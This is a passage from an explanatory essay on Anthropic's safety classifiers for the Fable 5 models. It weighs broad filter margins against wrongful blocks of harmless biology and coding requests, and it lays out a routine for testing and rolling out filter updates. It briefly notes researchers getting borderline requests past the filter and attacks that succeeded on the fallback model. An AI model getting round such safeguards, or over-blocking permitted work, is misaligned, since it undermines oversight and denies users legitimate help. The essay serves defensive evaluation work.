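But avoiding a delayed launch justifies the margin only for as long as the delay would have lasted. Anthropic narrowed the filter for everyday biology after 59 days, which is consistent with its estimate. The filter still restricted professional biology in November. Anthropic has a separate reason for that, since it considers the work itself risky, but it can't indefinitely defend the restriction as necessary for an early launch.

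A company can also easily let a temporary margin become permanent, because wrongful blocks mostly hurt users, while a serious miss could bring the company lawsuits or another government order. Publishing fallback rates for each subject would at least let customers see whether the margin is shrinking.

The suspension in June points to another drawback of broad filters. If a filter blocks many harmless things, people will find ways to get some of them through, and each discovery looks like a failure of the safeguards. Anthropic knew the Amazon researchers had gotten only borderline requests past the filter, but the government still restricted the model. With a narrower filter, the same answers might not have counted as a breach. But if the filter had no margin, even a small breach could produce a dangerous answer.

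Falling back to another model isn't always safer. paddo noted that in Anthropic's tests of attacks on Fable 5.1, every attack that succeeded did so on the fallback model.

On balance, the wide launch was reasonable for biology, where a miss could be catastrophic and the fallback was a good model. The extra coding blocks in July were harder to justify because they withheld answers people could get from many other models. In both cases, Anthropic told users more about the errors it had reduced than those it might have increased.

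### A routine for the next update

The silent comparison that helps detect poisoned data can also show what kind of change an update makes. The developer runs the new version beside the old one, without letting it block anyone, and collects the requests on which they disagree. If the update only raises the threshold, every disagreement will be a request that the old version blocks and the new one allows. A retrained classifier will usually also block some requests that the old one allowed. Those new blocks don't prove that it is better, so people still have to check the disagreements.

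Reading a random sample of the requests that the old and new versions treat differently will reveal the false positives but probably not the misses. In the example with the higher threshold, the new version allows about 40,000 requests that the old one blocked, and ten of them are harmful. A reviewer who read 1,000 would have only about a 22% chance of finding any of the ten. The developer could instead have a slower, more accurate model check all 40,000. If that model caught 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, people would need to read only about 409 requests to find nine of the ten.

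To compare the classifiers themselves, the developer can adjust the new version until it wrongly blocks the same share of ordinary traffic as the old one, then test both against the same fresh attacks. If the new version misses fewer, it is better at that level of strictness, and the developer can decide how much of the gain to use to reduce wrongful blocks. If the rules have changed too, reviewers should score both versions under the old rules and again under the new ones to find out how much of the improvement came from changing what counts as an error.

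The developer should first release the new filter to a small share of accounts, assigning versions by account rather than at random for each request. If one request in ten went to a looser filter, a persistent attacker would reach it after about ten tries. A small release can reveal broken software and unexpected complaints, but it includes too few harmful requests to measure misses. If 100 of 10 million requests are harmful, 1% of the traffic contains about one. When an attack is already under way, the developer may have to tighten the filter for everyone at once and measure the extra false positives afterwards.

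Appeals can show which harmless requests the new version still blocks. Anthropic's users can appeal by clicking thumbs-down on a fallback, sending a command from its programming tool or filling in a form. Reviewers should read random samples of both the appeals and the flags that nobody appealed, since many honest users won't bother to appeal.

Finally, before releasing the filter, the developer should set a date for reviewing it and write down which results would lead it to narrow or widen the margin. At launch, Anthropic said only that it hoped to narrow Fable 5's biology filter "as soon as possible", without giving a date that blocked biologists could plan around or that the company could be held to. The developer should review the filter sooner if a more capable model is due, or if other companies release models that can give the answers the filter blocks.
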